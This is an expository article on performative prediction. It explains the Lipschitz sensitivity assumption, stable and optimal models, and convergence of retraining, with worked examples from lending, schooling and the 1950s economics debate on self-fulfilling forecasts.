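# The Lipschitz Sensitivity Assumption in Performative Prediction, and Threshold Decisions in Medicine and Education

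## Predictions that change the data they are judged on

In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the distribution of the data it predicts. Forecasts about people often have this effect because somebody acts on them, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change tomorrow's weather. The machine-learning theory begins with *Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), which first appeared in 2020. Most of the guarantees since then assume that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) argue that this assumption fails in many applications, including medicine and education, because people there act when a prediction crosses a cutoff.

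The standard example is a bank that predicts whether loan applicants will default. Suppose the bank's model estimates one applicant's risk at 10 percent, and the bank considers this high and charges a steep interest rate. That rate makes the loan harder to repay, which raises the applicant's real risk to, say, 13 percent. The prediction was too low because the bank acted on it. When the bank later fits a new model to its own records, the model predicts 13 percent for such applicants, the bank raises the rate again, and the next batch of records changes too.

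A prediction like the bank's is self-fulfilling because acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely, whereas acting on a self-negating prediction makes the outcome less likely. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of traffic forecasts, which are self-negating because drivers jam the recommended route.

Economists worried about forecasts changing outcomes long before computer scientists did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a public forecast can still come true. Their argument requires the outcome to vary continuously with the forecast, so that a graph of outcome against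 forecast has no breaks. If both quantities lie between 0 and 1, the curve must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point forecast and outcome agree.

### The distribution map

A predictive model f_θ has parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. It takes a person's features x, such as income and open credit lines, and predicts an outcome y, such as default. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a single record z = (x, y). Squared loss, (y − f_θ(x))², is a common choice. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that all records come from one fixed distribution, and training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss on it.

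Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a *distribution map* D, where D(θ) is the data distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. They do not specify how deployment changes the data. D(θ) may differ from D(θ') because people changed their behavior, because an institution treated them differently, or both. The developer usually does not know the map and sees D(θ) only after deploying θ.

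The natural measure of a model's quality is then its *performative risk*, its average loss on the data that it itself produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

This quantity is hard to minimize because the parameters appear in both the loss and the distribution that the data come from. Most developers instead retrain by fitting a new model to the data that resulted from deploying the last one, deploying the new model, and repeating. Repeated risk minimization is an idealized form of this procedure, in which the developer sees the whole distribution at each round rather than a sample. It sets θ_{t+1} to the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_t).

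A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so that retraining on that data returns it unchanged. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that model itself produces, rather than all models on the same data.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to distinguish the two ideas. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the outcome Y is 1 with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX and 0 otherwise. The model forecasts that probability as 1/2 + θX and is scored by squared loss. The feature by itself shifts the probability by μX. The parameter ε is the strength of the feedback, meaning the fraction of the forecast shift θX that the forecast itself causes.

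Suppose μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, and the first model always forecasts even odds, θ = 0. The coin then has only its natural tilt, so the best fit to the data is θ = 0.1. Deploying this model adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the natural tilt, so the next fit is 0.12. Further rounds give 0.124 and 0.1248. Each round follows the rule θ_{t+1} = μ + εθ_t, and the sequence converges to the stable model, θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.125, which retraining leaves unchanged.

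For the optimum, split the average squared loss into the randomness of the coin, 1/4 − (μ + εθ)², and the squared error of the forecast, (μ + εθ − θ)². The sum simplifies to

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.167.

| Deployed θ | Forecast when X = +1 | Actual probability when X = +1 | Performative risk | Next θ under retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.2500 | 0.100 |
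| 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.620 | 0.2360 | 0.120 |
| 0.125 (stable) | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.2344 | 0.125 |
| 0.167 (optimal) | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.2333 | 0.133 |

The stable model predicts the coin's probabilities exactly. The optimal model exaggerates how lopsided the coin is, but has a lower loss because deploying it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A developer who started with the optimal model and retrained on the data collected under it would replace it with a worse one. The retrained model, θ = 0.133, has a loss of 0.2322 on that data, so it looks better than the optimal model, whose loss is 0.2333. But deploying the retrained model changes the coin, and its loss rises to 0.2340.

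There are two ways to lower performative risk, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning fits the model to the existing data, while steering shifts the data to where prediction is easier. In the coin example, moving from the stable model to the optimal one raises the loss on the existing data by about 0.0017, but the resulting shift in the data lowers it by about 0.0028.

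The same arithmetic applies to a self-negating coin. With ε = −0.2, retraining from 0 gives 0.1, 0.08, 0.084 and 0.0832, alternating above and below the stable value of about 0.083. The optimum, about 0.071, is now below the stable value, since a strong forecast would push the coin back toward even odds. The rule also applies beyond coins. Hardt studies retraining in which the next predictor equals a fixed signal plus a feedback coefficient times the current predictor. In Hardt's example of a video platform, the fixed signal is a video's quality, and the feedback arises because the platform gives more prominence to videos it predicts people will watch.

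In the coin example, the stable model is only slightly worse than the best one, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model is the worst model available. In a one-parameter case of this construction, θ lies between −1 and 1, deploying θ turns every data point into z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so θ shrinks towards the stable model, θ = 0. But the performative risk is θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. Each round of retraining therefore increases the performative risk, even though the new model is the best fit to the latest data.

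### Why developers want stable models anyway

When a deployed model loses accuracy, its developers refit and redeploy it, the data shift in response, and they must refit it again. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, present stability as the solution to this cycle. A developer who has deployed a stable model finds no reason in the resulting data to replace it, so the retraining can stop.

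Stopping also saves money. In their work on minimal deployments, the same two researchers give the example of a large social media platform that might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but manage only a few dozen new deployments a year. The bottleneck is then the organizational work of putting a model into production, so a procedure that needs thousands of rounds to settle is of little use.

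Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how a developer can check whether a model is stable. The developer collects data under the current model, fits the best model to those data, and sees whether it does any better than the current one. No such test exists for optimality, because data gathered under one model don't generally show how another would perform once deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. The comparison is fair, because a bank with a stable model knows that its predictions fit its current borrowers at its current rates but knows nothing about the borrowers it might have had at other rates.

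### Changing the features or changing the outcome

The bank's model influences its data in two ways. Its predictions affect the interest rates applicants are offered, which affect their chance of default, and applicants rearrange their finances to get a better prediction. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that the bank might deal with the first effect by predicting default at a given interest rate. They consider the second the harder problem.

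In this second kind of response, called *strategic classification*, people change their features to get a better prediction. The usual formal version starts with a baseline record (x, y). The person replaces x with the features x' that maximize the benefit under the deployed model minus the cost of moving from x to x', while the outcome y stays the same. Some features, such as age, cannot be changed. In the credit-scoring simulation that Perdomo and colleagues run, applicants want a low predicted risk, and the cost of a change grows with the square of its size. Each changeable feature therefore moves in proportion to its weight in the model, so a small change in the weights produces a small change in the applicants' features.

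A prediction can also change the outcome without changing the features. Kim and Perdomo (2022) named this *outcome performativity* in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*. In their setting, people's features x come from a fixed distribution, and the outcome is 1 with a probability that depends on both x and the model's prediction. Their main example is the early-warning system that many American school districts use to predict which students will fail to graduate. A low score cannot change a student's past test results, but it can lead the school to give the student extra help. If the help works, the student graduates, and a prediction that was correct when the school made it looks wrong.

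The biased coin belongs to this second type, and so do the clinics and schools that act on cutoffs. The definition requires that each person's outcome depend only on that person's own prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a real school has a limited budget, so help for one student may mean less for another. Navigation violates this requirement more clearly, because a driver's travel time depends on what the app told other drivers.

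Under outcome performativity, a low loss also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Squared loss favors predictable outcomes, and a student who is certain to drop out is as predictable as one who is certain to graduate. Kim and Perdomo therefore distinguish forecasting from steering toward a goal. A school that wants its students to graduate could use the loss 1 − y, which depends only on whether the student graduates and not on the accuracy of the prediction.

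### What the basic framework leaves out

The distribution map D(θ) depends only on the currently deployed model, so deploying the same model in two different years must produce the same data distribution. It describes the population after people have finished reacting to the model, however long that takes. Traffic may settle within hours of a new route recommendation, while borrowers can take years to learn what a lender rewards.

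*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) drops this simplification and lets the new distribution depend on both the deployed model and the previous distribution. This setting can describe applicants who adjust from the state they reached under the last model, or groups that hear about a new model at different times. Dependence on the previous distribution can make retraining diverge when it would otherwise converge. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome equals 1 plus ε times its previous value plus ε times the current prediction. Each retraining step is then 2ε times the size of the last, compared with ε times without the memory term. At ε = 0.6, retraining therefore diverges with the memory term but converges without it.

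The data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) treat the data at each moment as a mixture of the population's response to the model and an outside drift, such as a change of season or policy. The stable model and the optimal model then change over time, so a developer can at best track them.

Another simplification in the framework is that the data depend directly on the model's parameters, θ, even though most people see at most their own prediction. The framework therefore allows two sets of parameters that give identical predictions to produce different data.

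The definition of D(θ) allows two almost identical models to produce wildly different data. Perdomo and colleagues observe that a stable model may not exist in that case, so they add the sensitivity condition, which limits how fast the data may change as the model changes.

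## What the sensitivity assumption says

Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map *ε-sensitive* if, for every pair of models θ and θ',

W₁(D(θ), D(θ')) ≤ ε‖θ − θ'‖₂.

The left-hand side is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two data distributions that the models produce. The right-hand side contains the Euclidean distance between the two parameter vectors, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding entries. Mathematicians call a function with such a limit on its rate of change *Lipschitz*.

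The *sensitivity constant* is the smallest ε for which the inequality holds. If it is 0, every model produces the same data and, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, the problem reduces to ordinary supervised learning.

### The Wasserstein-1 distance

The Wasserstein-1 distance is also called the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, it is the least average distance the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other.

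Suppose four borrowers have 2, 3, 5 and 6 open credit lines under one model, and 1, 3, 3 and 6 under another. The distance between the two sets is the smallest average move that turns the first into the second. Here, the smallest average comes from moving the 2 to 1 and the 5 to 3. The four moves have lengths 1, 0, 2 and 0, so the distance is 0.75. Moving the 2 to 3, the 3 to 1 and the 5 to 3 also produces the second set, but the average move is 1.25. If the two models' parameters are 0.5 apart, ε must be at least 0.75/0.5 = 1.5.

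For a single yes-or-no outcome, coded as 1 or 0, the distance between two distributions is the difference in the probability of a 1. If the bank's interest rate raises an applicant's default risk from 10 to 13 percent, the distance is 0.03, because that much probability moves from 0 to 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that if each distribution sits entirely at one point, the distance between them is the distance between the points.

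In the biased-coin example, raising θ from 0.100 to 0.125 raises the probability of Y = 1 by 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.005 when X = +1 and lowers it by the same amount when X = −1. The Wasserstein-1 distance is therefore 0.005, and the sensitivity constant is 0.005 / 0.025 = 0.2. The self-negating coin, with feedback of −0.2, has the same constant because distances are never negative. The assumption therefore limits the size of the feedback but not its direction.

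### Smooth feedback and weak feedback

Farina and Perdomo write that earlier analyses required predictions to influence the data weakly and smoothly. The influence is smooth if the sensitivity assumption holds for some finite ε, and it is weak if that ε is also small enough for the loss function in use.

A map with a jump is not smooth, because an arbitrarily small change in θ can move the data by a fixed amount, and the ratio of the data's movement to the change in θ then has no upper limit. A map without jumps can also fail. Kehrenberg and colleagues illustrate their survey with a bell curve whose mean is the square root of a linear function of θ. In the simplest case, the mean is √θ. Changing θ from 0 to 0.01 moves the mean by 0.1, which is 10 times the change in θ. Changing θ from 0 to 0.0001 moves the mean by 0.01, which is 100 times the change in θ. The ratio has no finite bound ε,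 even though the mean varies continuously with θ. Smoothness in this sense is therefore stricter than the continuity that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon needed in the 1950s.

Whether feedback is weak depends on the loss as well as the data. The usual measure is the *feedback strength*, ρ = εβ/γ, which must be less than 1. Both β and γ describe the loss:

- β is a cap on how fast the gradient of the loss changes. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters, and it may change by at most β per unit of change in the record z or in θ.
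- γ is the least curvature of the loss as a function of θ. At a distance d from any point, the loss must lie at least γd²/2 above its tangent at that point.

A small shift in the data can move the fitted parameters a lot if β is large, but moves them less if γ is large, because the loss then has a sharper minimum. Together, the three constants limit how far the next fitted model can move per unit of change in the deployed one, which is why the classical convergence proof requires ρ to be below 1.

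Smooth feedback can still be strong enough to make retraining diverge, even when no one acts on a cutoff. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) simulates data from a bell curve with mean εθ, using the loss ½‖z − θ‖². The gradient of this loss is θ − z, so β and γ are both 1 and ρ equals ε. The mean is a straight-line function of θ, so it changes smoothly. But with ε = 1.5, deploying θ = 0.1 produces data with a mean of 0.15. The next model is therefore 0.15, followed by 0.225 and 0.3375, and the values keep growing with each retraining.

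The requirement that ρ be below 1 can be hard to meet. In a credit-scoring simulation, Perdomo and colleagues used a loss with γ of about 0.054 and β of at least 2, so ε had to be below about 0.027. Only one of the values they tried, 0.01, was small enough. They also tested retraining with a single gradient step each round. None of their values of ε met that method's stricter condition, yet it converged for the small ones. So when ρ is above 1, retraining is no longer guaranteed to converge, but it still may.

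### Where the assumption holds

The bell curve with mean εθ is the simplest case. Replacing θ with θ' shifts the whole curve by ε‖θ − θ'‖, so the inequality holds with equality. Perdomo and colleagues also let the parameters control the spread. If the means are ε₁ times one set of parameters and the standard deviations are ε₂ times another, the map is ε-sensitive with ε equal to the larger of |ε₁| and |ε₂|.

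The other standard case is strategic classification. In the credit-scoring simulation, an applicant with features x chooses new features x' to maximize

−θ·x' − ‖x' − x‖²/(2ε).

The first term is the benefit and the second is the penalty for changing. Setting the derivative to zero gives x' = x − εθ, where ε is larger when changes are easier to make. Under another model θ', the same applicant would move to x − εθ', which is ε‖θ − θ'‖ away. Moving every applicant from the first position to the second turns the first distribution into the second. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance over all ways of doing this, so it is at most ε‖θ − θ'‖.

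The response is smooth because applicants care about a continuous score. A given reduction in the score is worth the same to everyone, whatever score they start with. The formula moves everyone equally, including people already on the positive side of the decision boundary and people too far away to reach it, even though Farina and Perdomo describe the shift as an effort to reach that side. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026), the classifier only accepts or rejects, but applicants maximize the underlying score minus a cost, so they too all shift by the same amount.

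People who care only about being accepted behave differently. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest setting a loan applicant's benefit to 1 if the application is accepted and 0 if it is rejected. With the same quadratic cost, d²/(2ε) for moving a distance d, crossing the cutoff is worthwhile only if d is at most √(2ε), which is 2 when ε = 2. A rejected applicant who is 1.99 from the cutoff then moves 1.99 and gets the loan. If the model changes slightly and the cutoff is 2.01 away, the same applicant doesn't move at all.

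That applicant's response jumps, but whether the whole distribution jumps depends on how many applicants are at the same margin. So the standard example satisfies the assumption because researchers chose a benefit that varies continuously, not because they observed applicants responding that way.

### What ε depends on besides the world

Two developers could study the same population and the same set of models and still report different values of ε, because ε depends on how they parameterize the models and measure the data.

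Suppose deploying a two-parameter model puts all the data at z = (0.5θ₁, 0.5θ₂), and the loss is again ½‖z − θ‖². Then ε = 0.5, β = γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. If a developer replaces only θ₁, with φ₁ = 10θ₁, ε and β stay the same, but the loss becomes much flatter in the direction of φ₁, so γ falls to 0.01 and ρ rises to 50. The models, the data and the sequence of retrained models do not change. A high ρ may therefore result from a poor choice of parameterization rather than strong feedback.

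A nonlinear change of parameters can make the sensitivity assumption fail. Suppose the data have mean 0.5θ, and a developer describes the same models by φ = θ³. Moving φ from 0 to 0.001 moves θ from 0 to 0.1 and the mean from 0 to 0.05, so the mean changes 50 times as much as φ. This ratio grows without limit as φ approaches 0, so no finite ε satisfies the assumption in terms of φ.

Farina and Perdomo take the assumption to mean that small changes in predictions lead to small changes in the data, but they formally define it, as in the original, in terms of parameters. The two versions match only if parameters and predictions change together. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023), Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel replace the condition with one based on predictions.

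The distance also depends on the units of the features. If a new model leads applicants to raise their incomes by 500 dollars on average, the change adds 500 to the distance when income is measured in dollars and 0.5 when it is measured in thousands of dollars. A default in place of a repayment adds 1 in either case, so with income in dollars, even a large rise in defaults would add little to the distance. Perdomo and colleagues rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. Constants from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same scales.

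Mahrous and Di Pietro use *total variation* instead of Wasserstein-1 distance. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the credit-line example it is 0.5, because half of the probability must move, however far it moves. They study prediction sets that should contain the true outcome with, say, 90 percent probability, so they need to limit changes in the probabilities of events. A small Wasserstein-1 distance doesn't limit those changes, because a tiny shift can move many outcomes across the edge of a set.

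The two distances can differ greatly. If all the data are at one point and move by 0.001, the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.001, but total variation is 1, its maximum. The shift from x to x − εθ can therefore satisfy the original assumption but have no finite constant under total variation. Mahrous and Di Pietro infer such a constant from the smoothness of the applicants' responses, but this step also requires that the applicants' features not clump at single values.

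### Tree ensembles

Tree ensembles are often used on tables of records like those kept by banks and schools. Each decision tree sorts people into groups by a series of questions, such as whether their income is below $40,000, and assigns a number to each final group. The ensemble adds up or averages the numbers from many trees.

A decision tree has no natural parameter vector, because retraining can change the number of splits and the features they use. A developer could code "split on income" as 1 and "split on age" as 2, but the distance between the two models would then depend on an arbitrary numbering. The classical theory also assumes that the set of parameters is convex, so that any point between two models is also a model, but no model lies halfway between splitting on income and splitting on age.

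For a tree ensemble, then, the assumption has a definite meaning only after someone chooses a distance between models. One option is to keep the questions fixed and retrain only the numbers in the final groups, which form an ordinary vector. This makes ε well defined, but only for a much more limited kind of retraining. Another option is to measure the distance between models by how much their predictions differ.

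The same problem arises when an institution changes the type of model it uses. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a recorded distribution map relies on one interpretation of θ, so the developer can't change the model's architecture afterwards. A school that replaces a logistic regression with a tree ensemble can't reuse its old estimate of ε.

### Measuring ε

Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a real distribution map by deploying a series of models and collecting the data that each produced. They note that doing so would be expensive and sometimes unethical, and would show the map only at the models that were deployed.

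This last limitation is especially serious for ε, which is a worst case over all pairs of models. A developer who deploys two models and divides the distance between their data by the distance between their parameters gets only a lower bound on ε, but needs an upper bound to know that ρ is below 1. Mahrous and Di Pietro advise estimating their version of the constant before full deployment, for example from pilot deployments. A pilot can show that feedback is too strong, but it can't rule out a jump between the models tested.

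Developers can learn more about the map by assuming a form for it. In *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026), the developer knows the family of distributions, such as bell curves, and estimates how its parameters depend on θ. A developer could calculate ε from the fitted map, but the result would depend on the assumed form. If every candidate map is smooth, the fitted map will have a finite ε even if the real one does not.

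Cutoffs also often determine which outcomes the institution sees. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study this problem using two constants related to ε but distinct from it. L_x limits how fast the probability of repayment changes with an applicant's features, and L_θ limits how fast it changes with the model. They show that data on accepted applicants alone generally can't identify either constant under a fixed cutoff. Two populations may repay at identical rates above the cutoff and at very different rates below it, and the bank's records would look the same for both.

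To fix this, they propose that the bank accept some applicants at random. They tested this by bounding L_x in a lending simulation where its true value was 0.15, assuming that repayment follows a logistic curve. The curve's slope is at most a quarter of the length of its coefficient vector, so an upper confidence limit on that length gives an upper limit on L_x. The table shows their 95 percent limits, averaged over ten runs.

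| Applicants accepted at random | Estimated upper limit on L_x | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.457 | 0.148 |
| 1,000 | 0.331 | 0.129 |
| 2,000 | 0.287 | 0.062 |
| 10,000 | 0.207 | 0.034 |

With 200 applicants, the estimated upper limit is about three times the true value, and with 10,000 it is still 38 percent too high. An overestimate is safe because the method Valdrighi and colleagues use needs only a valid upper limit. When they ran it with 0.287 instead of 0.15, the performative risk rose by only 0.001, though the model ended up farther from the stable one. They treat the estimate as a heuristic because repayment in the simulation doesn't follow a logistic curve. To make the estimate, a real bank would also have to lend to many people it expected to default.

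L_θ is closer to ε because it concerns the effect of the model, but Valdrighi and colleagues report no estimates of it. It is harder to estimate because θ is the same for every applicant during a single deployment, so its effect cannot be distinguished from the general level of repayment. Under the same logistic assumption, a bank whose model has ten parameters would need at least eleven different deployments, each with some random acceptance, to separate the two. Even then, the bank would know only how the model affects repayment, while ε also covers changes in the applicants' features.

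## What the assumption makes provable

The sensitivity assumption became standard because it supports a simple convergence theorem. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if the feedback strength ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, exactly one model is stable, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Economists in 1954 had shown only that a correct public forecast can exist. The newer theorem also gives a procedure for finding the stable model and an upper bound on the number of rounds needed.

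### Why retraining converges

Write G(θ) for the model that best fits the data produced by θ, so that each round of retraining replaces θ with G(θ). Imagine two copies of the world, with θ deployed in one and θ' in the other. The data differ, so the refitted models G(θ) and G(θ') usually differ too. The proof shows that retraining brings the two models closer together:

‖G(θ) − G(θ')‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ'‖.

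The average loss on D(θ) is lowest at G(θ). Its curvature is at least γ, so its gradient grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from that minimum. The gradient at G(θ') therefore has length at least γ‖G(θ) − G(θ')‖. If that gradient is small, the two refitted models, G(θ) and G(θ'), must be close together.

The gradient at G(θ') is small because G(θ') is the best fit to slightly different data. On its own data, D(θ'), the average gradient at G(θ') is zero, so any gradient on D(θ) comes from the difference between the two distributions. (A best fit on the edge of the allowed parameter set may have a nonzero gradient, but no allowed move lowers the loss, and the proof needs only that.)

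A result called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality turns the difference between the distributions into a limit on the gradient. It equates the Wasserstein-1 distance with the largest gap that can arise between two distributions' averages of the same function, if the function's slope is at most 1. The proof uses the easier half of this result. Moving a bit of probability by a distance m changes a function with slope at most β by at most βm. Averaged over the cheapest way of turning one distribution into the other, the change is at most β times the Wasserstein-1 distance. In any fixed direction, the loss gradient is such a function of the record z. Therefore

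γ‖G(θ) − G(θ')‖ ≤ βW₁(D(θ), D(θ')) ≤ εβ‖θ − θ'‖,

and dividing by γ gives the factor ρ.

The proof uses the sensitivity assumption only in the last inequality. Without it, we can still prove that the refitted models differ by at most β/γ times the distance between the data they were fitted to. But if two almost identical models can produce very different data, retraining could still move them further apart.

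The rest follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem, which applies to any map that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below 1. There can't be two different stable models, because retraining would leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together, which is impossible. Repeated retraining must also converge, because each step is at most ρ times as long as the one before, so the total length of the steps is finite.

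### How long it takes

After t rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most ρᵗ times the starting distance. In the biased-coin example, β equals γ, so ρ = ε = 0.2. The stable model is 0.125, and the first four models are 0, 0.1, 0.12 and 0.124, so their distances from it are 0.125, 0.025, 0.005 and 0.001. Each distance is exactly a fifth of the one before, so no general proof could give a smaller factor than ρ.

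Convergence slows sharply as ρ approaches 1. Cutting the distance to a hundredth of its starting value takes at most 7 rounds when ρ is 0.5, 44 when it is 0.9 and 459 when it is 0.99. For a platform that deploys 36 times a year, 44 rounds would take over a year and 459 rounds would take more than twelve years.

These figures apply when the developer sees the whole distribution at each round. With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence to within a distance δ of the stable model, but only for ρ below 1/2, because they allow the sampling error to be as large as the shift in the data. Their proof also uses a sample size that grows like 1/(εδ)ᵐ, where m is the number of entries in each record. The records in their credit data have ten features and one outcome, so halving δ would multiply the sample size by 2¹¹, or 2,048. Real retraining may need far fewer records, but the simulation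 is no evidence on this because it treats the data set as the whole population.

### How far the stable model is from the best one

The assumption also limits the distance between stable and optimal models. Let L_z be a cap on how fast the loss changes as the record z changes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model θ_PS and every optimal model θ_PO satisfy

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

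To see why, let d be the distance between the stable and optimal models. The stable model is the best fit to its own data, so the optimal model's loss on that data is higher by at least γd²/2. On its own data, the optimal model's loss is no higher than the stable model's loss on the stable model's data. The optimal model's loss must therefore be at least γd²/2 lower on its own data than on the stable model's data. The two models' data differ by at most εd, which can change the loss by at most L_zεd. So γd²/2 is at most L_zεd, which rearranges to the bound.

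In the coin example, γ is 2, and L_z is 1 as long as forecasts stay between 0 and 1. The bound is then 2 × 1 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.2, while the true distance between the two models is about 0.042.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. In the example from Miller and colleagues where the only stable model is the worst one available, ε is 0.75 and both L_z and γ are 1. The bound is then 1.5, but no model is more than 1 away from the stable one, so the theorem doesn't rule out any model, even though ρ is 0.75 and retraining converges. A stable model is reliably close to optimal only if ε is small compared with γ/L_z, and ρ below 1 doesn't ensure that.

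The optimum can also be hard to find even when ρ is below 1. If the coin's feedback ε is between 1/2 and 1, the coefficient of θ² in its performative risk, 1 − 2ε, is negative, so the risk curves downward. The lowest point is then at one end of the allowed range, and a developer who follows the slope downhill may reach the other end instead.

### A loss that defeats retraining

Perdomo and colleagues also show that removing any one condition can make retraining fail. In one counterexample, the response is smooth and the feedback can be arbitrarily weak, but the loss has no curvature. The model is a number θ between −1 and 1, deploying it makes the outcome y equal to εθ, and the loss is βyθ.

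Suppose the developer deploys θ = 0.3. The outcome is then 0.3ε, so a model φ has loss 0.3εβφ on these data. This loss increases linearly with φ, so it is lowest at φ = −1, the bottom of the allowed range. Deploying −1 makes the outcome −ε and reverses the slope, so the next model is 1, and retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever. The only stable model is 0, where the outcome is 0 and every model has the same loss, but retraining never reaches it from any other starting point. Making ε a thousand times smaller does not stop the alternation, because even the slightest slope puts the minimum at one end of the range. Because γ = 0, the proof cannot infer from a small gradient that the model moves only a little.

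Adding a penalty that increases the loss's curvature fixes this. With ε = 0.01 and β = 1, adding 0.05φ² to the loss makes γ equal to 0.1. Each new model is then −0.1 times the last, so retraining goes from 0.3 to −0.03 to 0.003 and converges to 0. More generally, Perdomo and colleagues show that for a smooth convex loss and ε below 1, a suitable penalty makes retraining converge to a model whose performative risk exceeds the lowest possible by an amount of order √ε/(1 − ε). They also used a penalty in the credit-scoring simulation, because the logistic loss is not strongly curved everywhere.

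The other counterexamples concern β and ε. A loss with a kink, where the gradient changes abruptly, can make retraining alternate between two distant models. If the outcome is 1 + εθ and the loss is (y − θ)², each new model is 1 + εθ. At ε = 1, every round adds 1, so the models grow without bound and no stable model exists. This second case shows that the threshold for guaranteed convergence is exactly ρ = 1.

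### Existence needs only continuity

A stable model can exist even when retraining fails to find it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one exists under three conditions, with no limit on ρ. The loss must be convex in θ and continuous, the distribution map must be ε-sensitive for some finite ε, and the parameter set must be compact (bounded and including its edges).

The proof that a stable model exists uses the set of all best fits to D(θ). By continuity, if a sequence of deployed models approaches some θ and their best fits approach some φ, then φ is a best fit to D(θ). By convexity, any point between two best fits is also a best fit. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some θ belongs to its own set of best fits, which is the definition of a stable model. The proof needs the sensitivity assumption only to ensure that D(θ) varies continuously with θ, so the size of ε doesn't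 matter.

A stable model can exist even when the Lipschitz condition fails. The bell curve with mean √θ has an infinite sensitivity constant, but with the loss ½(z − θ)² and θ between 0 and 4, it has two stable models, 0 and 1. Each refit replaces θ with √θ, so retraining from 0.01 gives 0.1, 0.316, 0.562 and 0.750 and converges to 1, while retraining from exactly 0 stays there. Retraining can therefore converge without the Lipschitz condition, but the guarantee of a single stable model is lost.

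Whether a stable model exists can also depend on compactness. In the example where each round adds 1, limiting θ to at most 10 creates a stable model at 10. Its forecast is 10 and the outcome is 11, so the model is stable only because the developer isn't allowed to go higher. If the response is discontinuous, there may be no stable model even in a compact set, as Perdomo and colleagues show with an outcome that flips at a cutoff.

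### The continuity premise since 1954

The existence proof grew out of the economists' arguments about public forecasts. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices, while Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters to the expected winner or to the underdog. Both arguments use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Kakutani's theorem generalizes. In the simplest form of Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from a solid ball to itself leaves at least one point in place.

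The philosopher Roger Buck later took the theorem to be about a forecaster who keeps adjusting the forecast to the public's last reaction until the sequence converges. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that this was a tempting mistake. Suppose that when a traffic service forecasts that a share p of drivers will take the highway, a share 1 − p takes it. A forecast of 0.5 comes true, but a service that starts at 0.3 and always repeats the last outcome alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, never reaching 0.5. The drivers' response is continuous, so a correct forecast exists, but ρ is 1 under squared loss, so nothing guarantees convergence.

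Others attacked the premise of continuity. In the 1980s the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon had no right to use continuous variables, and that mathematics alone can't establish what is possible in society. Aubert broadened his criticism in a 1984 article, "Spurious Mathematical Modelling". In its introduction, reproduced in MacTutor's *Karl Aubert on mathematical modelling*, he attributes the popularity of such models partly to the prestige that mathematics gained from physics. Simon returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). In 1998 the cosmologist John Barrow wrote in a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* that Brouwer's theorem can't be applied to discrete things like choices.

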